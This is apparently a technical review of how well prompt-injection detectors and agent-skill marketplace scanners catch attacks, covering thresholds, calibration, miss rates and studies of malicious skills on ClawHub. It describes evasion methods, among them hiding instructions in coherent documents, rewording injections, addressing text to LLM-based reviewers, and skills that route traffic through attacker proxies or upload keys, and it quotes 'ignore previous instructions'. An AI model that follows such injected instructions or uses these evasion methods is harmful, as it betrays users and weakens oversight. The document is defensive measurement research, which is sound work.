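Suppose that a detector's score *p* really is the probability that an item is an attack. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. Passing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, which rearranges to

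p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 500 times as bad, the best threshold is 1/501, or about 0.002, so the operator should block an item even when it is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. He points out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy, which counts every error equally, so they implicitly use a threshold of 0.5.

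The consequences of a decision can also differ between items. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment, because this may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because this annoys the customer. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves an honest one. It should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $5,000 payment if it is above 2.3%. By the same reasoning, an agent that can transfer money needs a lower threshold than one that only summarises web pages, and a vendor doesn't know which one a customer is running.

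### The correction for prevalence

Developers often train detectors on roughly equal numbers of attacks and benign texts. Jacob and colleagues, for example, used about 10,000 of each. A score of 0.5 from such a detector means the text would be equally likely to be an attack or benign in a balanced collection. In real traffic with one attack per 10,000 items, the same text is almost certainly benign.

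Elkan proves a formula for this correction. For a detector trained on balanced data and used where the prevalence is *b*, the corrected probability is

p′ = p × b / [p × b + (1 − p) × (1 − b)]

With b = 0.0001, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.0001 and a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.01. The score has to reach 0.9999 before the text is as likely to be an attack as not.

Costs and prevalence therefore pull the threshold in opposite directions. Expensive misses lower it and rare attacks raise it. Combining the two formulas gives these thresholds for the detector's original, uncorrected score:

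| Prevalence | Miss costs the same as a false alarm | Miss costs 500 times as much | Miss costs 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

A threshold of 0.5 is right in two of the nine cells, including one where a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The 0.5 threshold is a convention, much like the rule that a file is malware if four or five antivirus engines flag it.

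The correction assumes that only the proportions of attacks and benign texts have changed since training, not the kinds of text in each group. Text that agents read often breaks this assumption, so the formulas show which way to move a threshold but seldom give a number an operator can use directly.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The formulas also require calibrated scores. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 are attacks. Many detectors aren't calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple and popular method, tends to rank items correctly but give scores too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding the threshold for such a classifier by experiment.

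Another common remedy is temperature scaling. If *z* is the detector's raw output before conversion to a probability, the rescaled score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A developer chooses the temperature *T* to fit a set of labelled examples. A value above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, but no score crosses it, because z = 0 gives 0.5 at any temperature. Lan and colleagues fitted *T* for the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 on 2,000 examples. The average score of the attacks the model missed rose from 0.011 to 0.287, but at a threshold of 0.5 it still missed the same 39,119 attacks. To catch any of them, an operator would also have to lower the threshold.

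### Moving a threshold to new text

An operator might choose a threshold using clean data instead of accepting the default. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this approach on ProtectAI v2 and both versions of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the benign prompts in the deepset collection. The thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, far below 0.5. Biswas then ran the detectors on other data with the same thresholds.

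The other data included role-play and jailbreak prompts, and short BIPIA emails and tables with an instruction added at the end. Biswas divided the BIPIA attacks into harmful attacks, which insert scams or misinformation, and hijack attacks, which change the form of the model's answer, such as by switching it to code, emoji or another language. He left out BIPIA's ordinary requests, such as asking for a book recommendation, because a detector is arguably right to give them low scores.

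| | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen threshold | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| FNR, deepset prompts | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| FNR, jailbreak prompts | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| FNR, harmful attacks in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| FNR, hijack attacks in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| FPR, clean documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| FPR, NotInject | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

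With fixed thresholds, the FNR ranged from 1% to 97%. All three detectors missed more than half of the attacks even on deepset, the dataset Biswas used to set the thresholds. The FPR didn't stay at 1% either. ProtectAI v2 flagged 40% of the clean documents and still missed about two thirds of the attacks when they were added to those documents.

Each FNR in the table would be the same or higher at the default threshold of 0.5, because raising a threshold never catches more attacks. Biswas gives enough information to estimate the increase for the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2. Its average score on the harmful attacks was about 0.09, so at most 19% of them can have scored 0.5 or more. Its FNR on them, which was 21.7% at the frozen threshold, would therefore be at least 81% at the default. Its average score on the 150 hijack attacks was 0.003, so it would catch at most one of them at the default.

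The samples were small, with 399 benign deepset prompts and only 60 harmful attacks, so about four benign prompts determined each threshold. The documents were also very short. Half of the inputs with an embedded instruction had 19 tokens or fewer, far fewer than a typical web page or email thread.

### How confident the misses are

Biswas also measured how low the detectors scored the attacks they missed. His severity metric, S, is the average of 1 − p over all missed attacks, where p is the detector's score. If a detector misses three attacks with scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, S is 0.98. A value near 1 means the detector confidently classified the missed attacks as benign.

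S was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and type of attack with enough misses to measure. It is this high partly because a missed attack must score below the threshold, so S is always above 1 minus the threshold. A threshold of 0.004, for example, guarantees an S above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks scored 0.001 to 0.007 on average, well below the thresholds.

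The eBay results are better evidence of confident misses, because at a threshold of 0.5 a missed attack could have a severity (S) as low as 0.5. The average scores that Lan and colleagues report for missed attacks correspond to an S of 0.989 for the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2, 0.983 for the 22M version, 0.94 for the GPT-5.5 judge and 0.84 for Jev.

A standard check of a detector's calibration can fail to reveal attacks that the detector confidently scores as benign. The usual measure, the expected calibration error, sorts all items into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of attacks, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin. Confidently missed attacks fall into the lowest bin along with most of the benign items. If *m* of the *N* items are such attacks, they can add at most *m/N* to the error, so thirty in a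 million items would add at most 0.00003.

Biswas found that the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.062 on the harmful attacks and clean documents together, which looks good, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Attacks made up only 7% of the items, so even a detector that scored every attack at zero could have had an error of about 0.07 on the combined set.

Confident misses also limit the popular safeguard of sending uncertain cases to a slower, better reviewer. Biswas predicted that this would help little, since the missed attacks don't look uncertain. Lan and colleagues tried it with Jev and both versions of Prompt Guard 2, using the GPT-5.5 judge as the reviewer. The combined systems reached an FNR of 1% only when they sent about 92% of all items to the reviewer, and they then blocked 41% to 46% of benign items. Much of this overblocking was due to the reviewer's threshold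 of 0.053, which Lan and colleagues had chosen to avoid misses and which flagged 98.6% of benign items in a separate sample.

Their cost figures also show the effect of prevalence. They assumed that a false alarm costs 1, a miss 100 and a review 0.5, so the combined systems cost an average of about 1.35 to 1.39 per item. A program that blocked everything would have cost 0.12 per item, because 88% of the test items were attacks. The same program would be useless in real traffic, where nearly everything is benign.

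### Payload and context

To find out why the detectors missed so many attacks, Biswas varied two things separately. The injected instruction either had harmful wording or was a harmless-sounding hijack, and it appeared either alone or inside a document. The detectors' average scores were:

| Detector | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document | Harmless-sounding, alone | Harmless-sounding, in a document |
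|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.226 | 0.086 | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.105 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.056 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.003 |

An instruction becomes an indirect injection when it is placed in a document, so a good detector should score it higher there, or at least not much lower. ProtectAI v2's score for harmless-sounding instructions instead fell from 0.523 to 0.070. When Biswas surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of ordinary document text, the average score was 0.007, but with 600 characters of meaningless padding it was 0.600, so the extra length didn't cause the drop. A coherent document seems to make this detector miss the instruction.

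The 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 scored harmless-sounding instructions near zero wherever they appeared. Biswas concludes that it reacts to harmful content rather than to the presence of an injected instruction. A simpler explanation is that Meta designed it to detect explicit jailbreak techniques, and a plain request to answer in emoji isn't one. With scores this low, reducing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 or even 0.01 would not catch most of these attacks. Biswas also found that automatically rewording injections as ordinary prose can raise the detectors' miss rates further, although many of the reworded attacks no longer work.

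### Tests on live models

Missing an attack matters less if the attack wouldn't have worked. Biswas asked two small open models to summarise the 210 harmful and hijack documents, with no other defence in place. Qwen2.5-7B followed 41% of the injected instructions, and Qwen2.5-3B followed 43%. Requests to answer in emoji worked every time, and requests for encoded or translated answers worked a third to half of the time.

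ProtectAI v2 missed 64% to 68% of the attacks that worked, the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 53% to 60%, and the 22M version missed 97% to 98%. For the two larger detectors, the attacks they missed worked about as often (38% to 44%) as the ones they caught (37% to 46%), so there is no sign that they missed mainly weak attacks.

The success rates apply only to old, small, unprotected models. They are several times higher than the 8% success rate of injections from real web pages against models of similar size, so benchmark attacks may be more effective than those now in circulation. A request for emoji does little damage even if it succeeds, and none of these tests gave the model tools it could misuse.

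### A misplaced threshold or overlapping scores

A high FNR can result from a badly chosen threshold or from a detector that can't distinguish attacks from benign items. Suppose that every attack scores between 0.2 and 0.4 and every benign item scores below 0.1. The detector ranks every attack above every benign item, so its AUROC is 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 it misses every attack. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch them all without blocking any benign items. If the attacks instead have the same scores as benign items, any threshold that catches the attacks also blocks the benign items, and only a better detector will help.

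Biswas reports an apparent example of a misplaced threshold. He added a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B and, as with the other detectors, fixed its threshold using deepset's benign prompts. On the hijack attacks, the judge had an AUROC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of them. Its false positive rate on the clean documents was 0.1%, below the 1% he had aimed for, so the threshold was stricter than intended and a lower one would probably have caught more attacks.

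The AUROC alone doesn't determine how much more, and Biswas doesn't report the judge's FNR at a threshold chosen for the documents. In Liu's tests, a judge built on the same model had its threshold set on BIPIA itself, but caught only 1% of BIPIA's task-relevant attacks, which are similar to the hijacks. Liu used a different prompt and selection of attacks, but the result is a reason to doubt that a better threshold alone would fix the judge Biswas tested.

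For the three small detectors the diagnosis is more certain, because Biswas did choose new thresholds that flagged 1% of the clean documents:

| Detector | Attack group | AUROC | FNR, frozen threshold | FNR, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | Harmful | 0.444 | 65.0% | 98.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Hijack | 0.424 | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Harmful | 0.894 | 21.7% | 68.3% |
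| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Hijack | 0.625 | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Hijack | 0.585 | 96.7% | 100% |

Misses increased in every row because far more than 1% of clean documents had triggered an alarm at the frozen thresholds. ProtectAI v2 scored so many clean documents close to 1 that its new threshold rounded to 1.000. PIGuard's fall on AgentDojo at a 1% FPR has the same cause.

### High AUROC, low detection

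AUROC can only roughly separate the two causes. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a guardrail in which an LLM judge checks whether an agent's tool calls, and the data they return, fit the user's request. OpenAI tested six models as the judge on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a violation. The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, had an AUROC of 0.993 and caught 98.6% of violations at an FPR of 1%. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano had an AUROC of 0.943, which would count as good in many papers, but caught 0.0% of violations at the same FPR.

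That zero is a little misleading. In the same table, GPT-4.1 nano has a precision of 98.2% when it catches 80% of violations. That means about 7 false alarms among the 500 benign conversations, an FPR of roughly 1.5%. The model therefore probably gave the same top score to hundreds of violations and a few benign conversations. A threshold at that score exceeds the 1% limit, and any higher threshold catches nothing. Such ties are likely when judges state their confidence as a round number. OpenAI's example configuration uses a threshold of 0.7, but the table has no FNR for that setting.

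Jacob and colleagues measured detection at even lower false positive rates, on about 24,000 texts. Their own detector, PromptShield, comes in several sizes, two of which appear here:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
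| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |

The two PromptShield detectors have AUROCs only 0.022 apart, but at an FPR of 1% the smaller one misses 57% of attacks and the larger one 5%. These rates are somewhat optimistic because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. The last column, for an FPR of 0.05%, is also imprecise because at most about a dozen benign texts can have determined each threshold.

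Detection rates reported by vendors may also not hold in other tests at the same FPR. Meta reported that the first Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, compared with 12.8% in this test.

Which detector misses the fewest attacks can also depend on the test. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained a range of detectors on the same small collection of prompts and tested them on three unfamiliar collections. On a set that paired injections with NotInject's suspicious-looking benign texts, a simple model based on word counts had a higher AUROC than a fine-tuned DeBERTa (0.923 against 0.878). But at an FPR of 1%, DeBERTa caught 35% of attacks and the word-count model caught 23%. DeBERTa's result varied by about 19 points across three training runs, so this ranking is uncertain.

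They also tested LLM Guard, an open-source scanner that uses ProtectAI v2. On the NotInject set, it caught none of the attacks at an FPR of 1%, and 0.3% of them at an FPR of 5%. On a more conventional benchmark from the company Qualifire, it caught 33% at an FPR of 5%, slightly more than the best newly trained detector shown beside it.

Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor calibration explains why some detectors rank attacks well overall but miss most of them at a low FPR. They didn't test this, and it can't be the whole explanation. A low TPR at a 1% FPR means that some benign items score higher than most of the attacks. Temperature scaling, the remedy they propose, doesn't change the order of the scores, so the detector would still catch the same share of attacks at that FPR. Poor calibration can explain why a fixed threshold such as 0.5 performs badly.

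### Score bands and tuning on real traffic

Some vendors leave the threshold to the customer and publish a guide to the scores. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a score from 1 to 99, where 1 to 19 indicates a high likelihood of injection, 20 to 49 a moderate one and 50 to 99 a low one. Cloudflare suggests blocking scores below 20 for few false alarms, below 30 as a "good balance for most applications", and below 50 to catch more attacks. It gives no FNR or FPR for these settings, so a customer can't tell how many more attacks a cut-off of 50 would catch than one of 20.

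Cloudflare advises customers to tune the cut-off on their own traffic. It suggests logging every prompt that scores below about 40, reading those prompts, and then lowering the cut-off if there are false alarms or raising it if attacks are getting through. This is a sensible way to measure false alarms but a much weaker way to measure misses, because an attack that scores 90 is never logged. The customer would discover it only through its consequences or by also reading a sample of higher-scoring prompts.

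Tuning on real traffic does affect the false positive rate (FPR). In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal activations. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions, and applied them to ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. The actual FPR of one detector, MTK, was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. An operator who discovers this after launch will usually raise the threshold and so miss more attacks than the original test suggested. Even after recalibrating on real prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues found families of jailbreaks with a high AUROC but a low TPR.

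### Long documents

A threshold that works for one passage can also raise too many false alarms on long documents, because one flagged window (a segment of up to 512 tokens) is enough to flag the whole text. If each window has an FPR of 1% and the windows are independent, a benign document with 20 windows has an 18% chance of a false alarm, the same as a task with 20 tool outputs.

To keep the document's FPR at *F* with *n* windows, the FPR per window has to be

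f = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n)

| Windows | Document FPR at 1% per window | FPR per window for a document FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.01% |

For 20 windows, the false-alarm limit is about 0.05% per window, the strictest setting in Jacob and colleagues' tests. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.05% raised the larger PromptShield detector's FNR from 5% to 52%, and that of the first Prompt Guard from 87% to 98%. The smaller PromptShield detector caught nothing at 0.05%, because some benign texts had the highest possible score. Those tests used whole prompts, not windows cut from longer documents, so the exact rates may differ for windows. But tightening the limit can't reduce the FNR, because it never lowers the threshold.

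Windows from the same document are unlikely to be independent. If one page of a security manual triggers a false alarm, the next page may well trigger one too, and the share of documents affected would then be below 18%. An operator can allow for this by giving each document the score of its highest window and choosing the threshold on whole benign documents of typical length. A single threshold would still be too high for short documents and too low for long ones. Attackers can exploit a high threshold by placing one instruction in a long text, but repeating the instruction, as the military-glasses page does 24 times, gives the detector more chances to catch it.

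Measuring a false alarm rate as low as 0.05% per window takes a lot of benign text. An operator would need about 20,000 benign windows to see ten false alarms. The 399 prompts Biswas used to set his thresholds would produce 0.2 false alarms on average.

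## What do scanners miss in marketplaces of agent skills?

An agent skill is a folder that helps an AI agent do a particular task, such as extracting tables from PDF files. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the format, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and released as an open standard that December. Every skill has a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts and reference files. The agent starts with only the name and description, and loads the instructions when the description fits the user's request.

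A skill can contain ordinary malware, such as a script that copies the user's passwords and sends them to the attacker. But an attacker can also write instructions that make the agent do the damage itself, using ordinary commands and the user's access rights. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a supposed stock-analysis skill that routes every request through the attacker's proxy server. The attack is a single line of configuration, so an antivirus engine has no malicious program to recognise.

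Most prompt-injection detectors have difficulty with skills because they look for instructions in text that should contain only data, such as an email, and a skill consists of instructions throughout. Etteib and colleagues tested Attention Tracker, which detects injections from shifts in a model's attention. Its AUROC on skills was 0.564, barely better than random scoring.

Many malicious skills combine code and instructions. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk (2026, *Technical Report*) scanned 3,984 skills and manually confirmed 76 as malicious. Their detectors found malicious code in all 76 and prompt injection in 91%. The researchers argue that the injection prepares the agent to accept code that a person would normally reject. Real malicious scripts have also included text addressed to automated reviewers, which could mislead a scanner that relies on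 a language model.

### The ClawHub campaign

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. In February 2026, the security company Koi reported a campaign of malicious skills there, which it named ClawHavoc. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) says that Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, then raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew. Li and colleagues put the total at at least 1,184. The malicious skills included fake installation steps, disguised commands, password stealers and programs that give an attacker remote control of the machine.

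These totals depend partly on how researchers count copies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted a malicious skill again whenever it reappeared under a new name or author, and found that one party had produced more than 40 skills from a single pattern. A scanner could greatly lower its measured FNR by recognising one such pattern, as with the copied injections on web pages.

After reports like these, marketplaces began to scan skills automatically. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub was using VirusTotal and its own LLM-based scanner by March 2026. By the end of May, ClawHub had a larger system, ClawScan, which runs three scanners on each skill. A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, then classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious, based on the scanners' results and information about the skill's origin and moderation.

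Li and colleagues report that a July 2026 campaign elsewhere in the skill ecosystem stole keys and access tokens from developers' machines and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

Koc and colleagues published scan results for the 67,453 skills that were public on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. Some of the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and others for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

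| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using antivirus engines and reputation data | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords | 4,434 | 6.6% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with an LLM | 32,856 | 48.7% |

SkillSpector warns about risk, such as access to more data or tools than a skill needs, so it can flag a skill that isn't malicious. For example, one skill that openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files had a SkillSpector score of 100, but the registry judged it clean.

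More than half of the marketplace's skills (35,600) were flagged by at least one scanner. Of these, 29,153 (81.9%) were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the marketplace.

SkillSpector flagged 26,527 skills that no other scanner flagged, so its high flag rate accounts for most of the 81.9%. But the other two scanners, VirusTotal and static analysis, also rarely flagged the same skills. At least one of them flagged 9,073 skills, and both flagged only 586 of those (6.5%).

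Koc and colleagues also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

VirusTotal and static analysis gave the same result for 87.42% of skills, mostly because neither flagged them. Two unrelated scanners with these flag rates would agree on 86.70%, so κ = 0.0072 / 0.1330 = 0.054. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The other two pairs of scanners had κ values of 0.045 and 0.082.

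Low agreement doesn't prove that the scanners are inaccurate. A scanner that looks only for malicious programs and one that looks only for malicious instructions could both be very accurate and still rarely flag the same skill. To calculate a false negative rate, we also need to know which skills are attacks.

### The 206 malicious verdicts

The closest thing to that information in the ClawHub data is the registry's verdict. These are the shares of skills that each scanner flagged, by verdict:

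| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector flagged 14. If the rest were counted as misses, the false negative rates would be 27% and 93%, but neither is a clean estimate.

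The main problem is that which skills count as malicious depends partly on the scanners' own results. A VirusTotal flag is part of the evidence for the verdict, so an attack that VirusTotal misses is more likely to receive a verdict of suspicious or clean, and then it doesn't count as a miss. This makes VirusTotal's FNR look too low.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the flag affects the verdict. Suppose that an attack is *r* times as likely to receive a malicious verdict if VirusTotal flags it. The 56 misses among the 206 then have to count *r* times as much as the 150 detections, so

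true FNR = 56*r* / (150 + 56*r*)

| *r* | VirusTotal's true FNR |
|---|---|
| 1 (the flag has no effect) | 27% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 10 | 79% |

Nobody knows the real value of *r*. It is finite, because the registry judged 50 of the 206 skills malicious on other evidence when no scanner had flagged them. But *r* is infinite whenever people review only the skills that one detector has flagged, and that detector's measured FNR is then zero no matter how many attacks it misses. Snyk's main detectors, for example, each caught 90% to 100% of the 76 malicious skills, but its researchers had found those skills by reviewing what their own scanner flagged. They caution that the result holds only for their manually selected test set.

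SkillSpector's 93% miss rate, by contrast, is probably too high. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of skills overall, so flagging at random at that rate would have caught about 100 of the 206 skills, but it flagged only 14. Koc and colleagues explain that malware usually sits in bundled code, which SkillSpector doesn't fully examine. That would explain why it did no better than chance, but not why it flagged only about a seventh as many as chance would.

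Missing results may explain more of the gap. Koc and colleagues count a failed, outdated or missing scan as "not flagged", and a remark in their paper suggests that SkillSpector had no usable result for most of the malicious skills. If 150 of the 192 unflagged skills had no usable result, SkillSpector would have missed 42 of the 56 it actually scanned, an FNR of 75%. Even then, a scanner that reports risk has not necessarily failed when it doesn't warn about known malware.

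The malicious group also doesn't match the set of real attacks. One skill is in the group because it promotes ways to bypass CAPTCHAs and bot detection. This breaks the marketplace's rules but doesn't necessarily harm the person who installs it, so an antivirus engine that passes it hasn't missed malware. Another skill has a VirusTotal detection and contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but its verdict is only "suspicious", pending human review.

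The comparison could reverse if even a small share of the much larger suspicious group were attacks. If 1% were, there would be 255 attacks, more than all the skills judged malicious. If the scanners flagged these attacks as often as they flag other suspicious skills, adding them to the 206 would raise VirusTotal's FNR to about 60% and lower SkillSpector's to about 55%.

Koc and colleagues acknowledge these limits and advise against treating the verdicts as ground truth. They say people have independently confirmed that some of the skills are malicious, but they have not released those labels. The labels could support a better estimate of what scanners miss if the reviewers didn't rely on the scanners to choose which skills to examine.

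### Checking flags against the surrounding project

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 skills from GitHub and three marketplaces in early 2026. On ClawHub, VirusTotal had flagged 36% of the skills it scanned, and OpenClaw's scanner had flagged 42%. These rates don't give FNRs, because a scanner that flags 36% of skills could be catching every malicious skill or none of them.

VirusTotal's rate is also much higher than the 7.7% that Koc and colleagues found at the end of May. Between the two studies, the number of ClawHub skills with a VirusTotal result grew by about 53,000, but the number flagged grew by only about 800. Either the new skills were exceptionally clean or, more likely, the rule for turning VirusTotal's output into a flag had changed.

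Holzbauer and colleagues also compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, a marketplace that lists skills hosted on GitHub. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them:

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,032 |
| 2 | 1,629 |
| 3 | 540 |
| 4 | 168 |
| 5 | 33 |

A scanner built on GPT-5.3 flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner had flagged. The GPT-5.3 scanner flagged about 27% of all the Skills.sh skills it examined, so it was only slightly more likely to flag a skill if Cisco's scanner had flagged it too.

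To find out how many flags were false alarms, the researchers examined the GitHub projects containing skills that both of these scanners had flagged. A skill that reads passwords may look dangerous alone but make sense as part of a password manager. An LLM compared each skill with its project's documentation and code, and 15 of 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

That percentage probably underestimates the share of real attacks. The LLM read at most three code files per project and 100 lines of each file, and an attacker can write a project that matches the malicious skill. Two researchers checked a random sample by hand and judged all 18 available projects benign, but with a sample that small, as many as 15% of the flagged cases could still be malicious at the usual 95% confidence level.

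The study gives no FNR because the researchers rechecked only flagged skills. They excluded ClawHub from the recheck because its skills have no linked GitHub project. The results suggest that many scanner flags are false alarms, so an FNR that counted every flagged skill as an attack would be meaningless.

### Searching with an attention-based detector

Etteib and colleagues built a detector that needs much less computation than having a large model read every skill in full. It splits a skill into short passages, such as paragraphs and code blocks. It then runs the whole skill through a small language model and measures how much attention each passage receives, meaning how strongly it influences the model's processing. An LLM judge scores the five passages that receive the most attention, and the detector flags the skill if any score is above a threshold. The researchers reason that an agent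 will follow a malicious instruction only if the instruction draws its attention.

In a laboratory test, the researchers planted attacks in 21 skills and left 120 clean. They set a strict detection threshold to avoid false alarms. The detector raised no false alarms but missed 10 of the 21 attacks, an FNR of 48%. With so few attacks, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 70%. The researchers knew where every attack was, so they could measure the FNR directly, but it applies only to the kind of attack they planted.

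They then scanned 134,934 skills from ClawHub, Skills.sh and a third marketplace, LobeHub. For comparison, they also had the same judge read full skills. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 skills that one or both methods had flagged:

| Result of the review | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Security tools that could be used for attacks | 80 |
| False alarms | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83%, or 131 of the 158 skills in the malicious and false-alarm groups. This excludes the disputed cases, which are nearly as numerous as the confirmed attacks. Including them would put precision between 47%, if all were benign, and 90%, if all were malicious.

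The detector missed 22 of the 131 malicious skills (17%), and the judge reading full skills missed 50 (38%). If the labels are right, the two FNRs are at least this high, because the reviewers never saw skills that neither method flagged. The overlap between two detectors can help estimate how many attacks both missed, but these two use the same judge and so probably make many of the same mistakes.

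The attention-based detector caught 68 of 82 skills that hid their purpose behind a useful function, while the judge reading full skills caught 37. One of these skills looked like a tool for preparing software for release, but it collected files containing passwords and keys and uploaded them to "team shared storage". Etteib and colleagues suggest that pages of harmless documentation distract a judge that reads the whole skill.

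On a smaller set of 65 malicious skills from the same review, SkillSpector missed 52 (80%) and Cisco's scanner missed 55 (85%). These aren't marketplace FNRs either, because the set leaves out attacks that both of the researchers' own methods missed. The true rates could be lower if the scanners caught many of those attacks, or higher if they tended to miss them too.

The 78 skills in this comparison included 13 benign ones. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 78 (18%), whereas it flagged nearly half of all skills on ClawHub. The two studies therefore probably used different versions of SkillSpector or different cut-offs, which makes it even harder to apply the 80% figure to ClawHub.

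### A benchmark of 78 malicious skills

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, do give direct miss rates. Their benchmark, SkillVetBench, has 78 ClawHub skills that they call confirmed malicious and 22 benign ones. They compared their own two-stage method with existing scanners, including VirusTotal and ClawScan:

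| Type of threat | Skills | Missed by ClawScan | Missed by VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection (running unintended system commands) | 27 | 14 | 18 |
| Prompt injection | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| Unsafe file operations | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Memory poisoning (corrupting what the agent stores for later) | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Data exposure | 5 | 1 or 4 | 5 |
| Supply chain (installing unchecked software) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
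| Privilege abuse | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 78 | 49 or 52 | 63 |

The paper gives two conflicting results for ClawScan on data exposure, so ClawScan's overall false negative rate is either 63% or 67%. VirusTotal's is 81%. VirusTotal missed all 19 prompt injections, as we would expect of antivirus engines, which have little to match in a paragraph of ordinary English.

But these rates depend on labels that the scanners may have influenced. ClawHub's own review system labeled the skills, and Hossain and colleagues state that public scanners had already flagged every malicious sample. The benchmark therefore could not include an attack that all of those scanners missed. The researchers ran only 10 skills in a sandbox. Their own method rated 6 of the 78 as malicious and the other 72 as suspicious.

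Some of the threats are also security weaknesses rather than attacks by the skill's author. One skill for searching the social network Xiaohongshu stores the user's text in the agent's memory without checking it, an easy mistake for a careless developer that could let an outsider plant instructions there.

Hossain and colleagues report no misses and no false alarms for their own method. Its first stage uses an LLM judge, and they also tested different models in that role. The method found vulnerabilities in 35% of skills with Mixtral-8x7B as the judge and in 95% with Qwen2.5-32B. If this test used the same 100 skills, Mixtral missed at least 43 of the 78 malicious skills and Qwen flagged at least 17 of the 22 benign ones.

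## How can misses be counted when nobody has a list of all the attacks?

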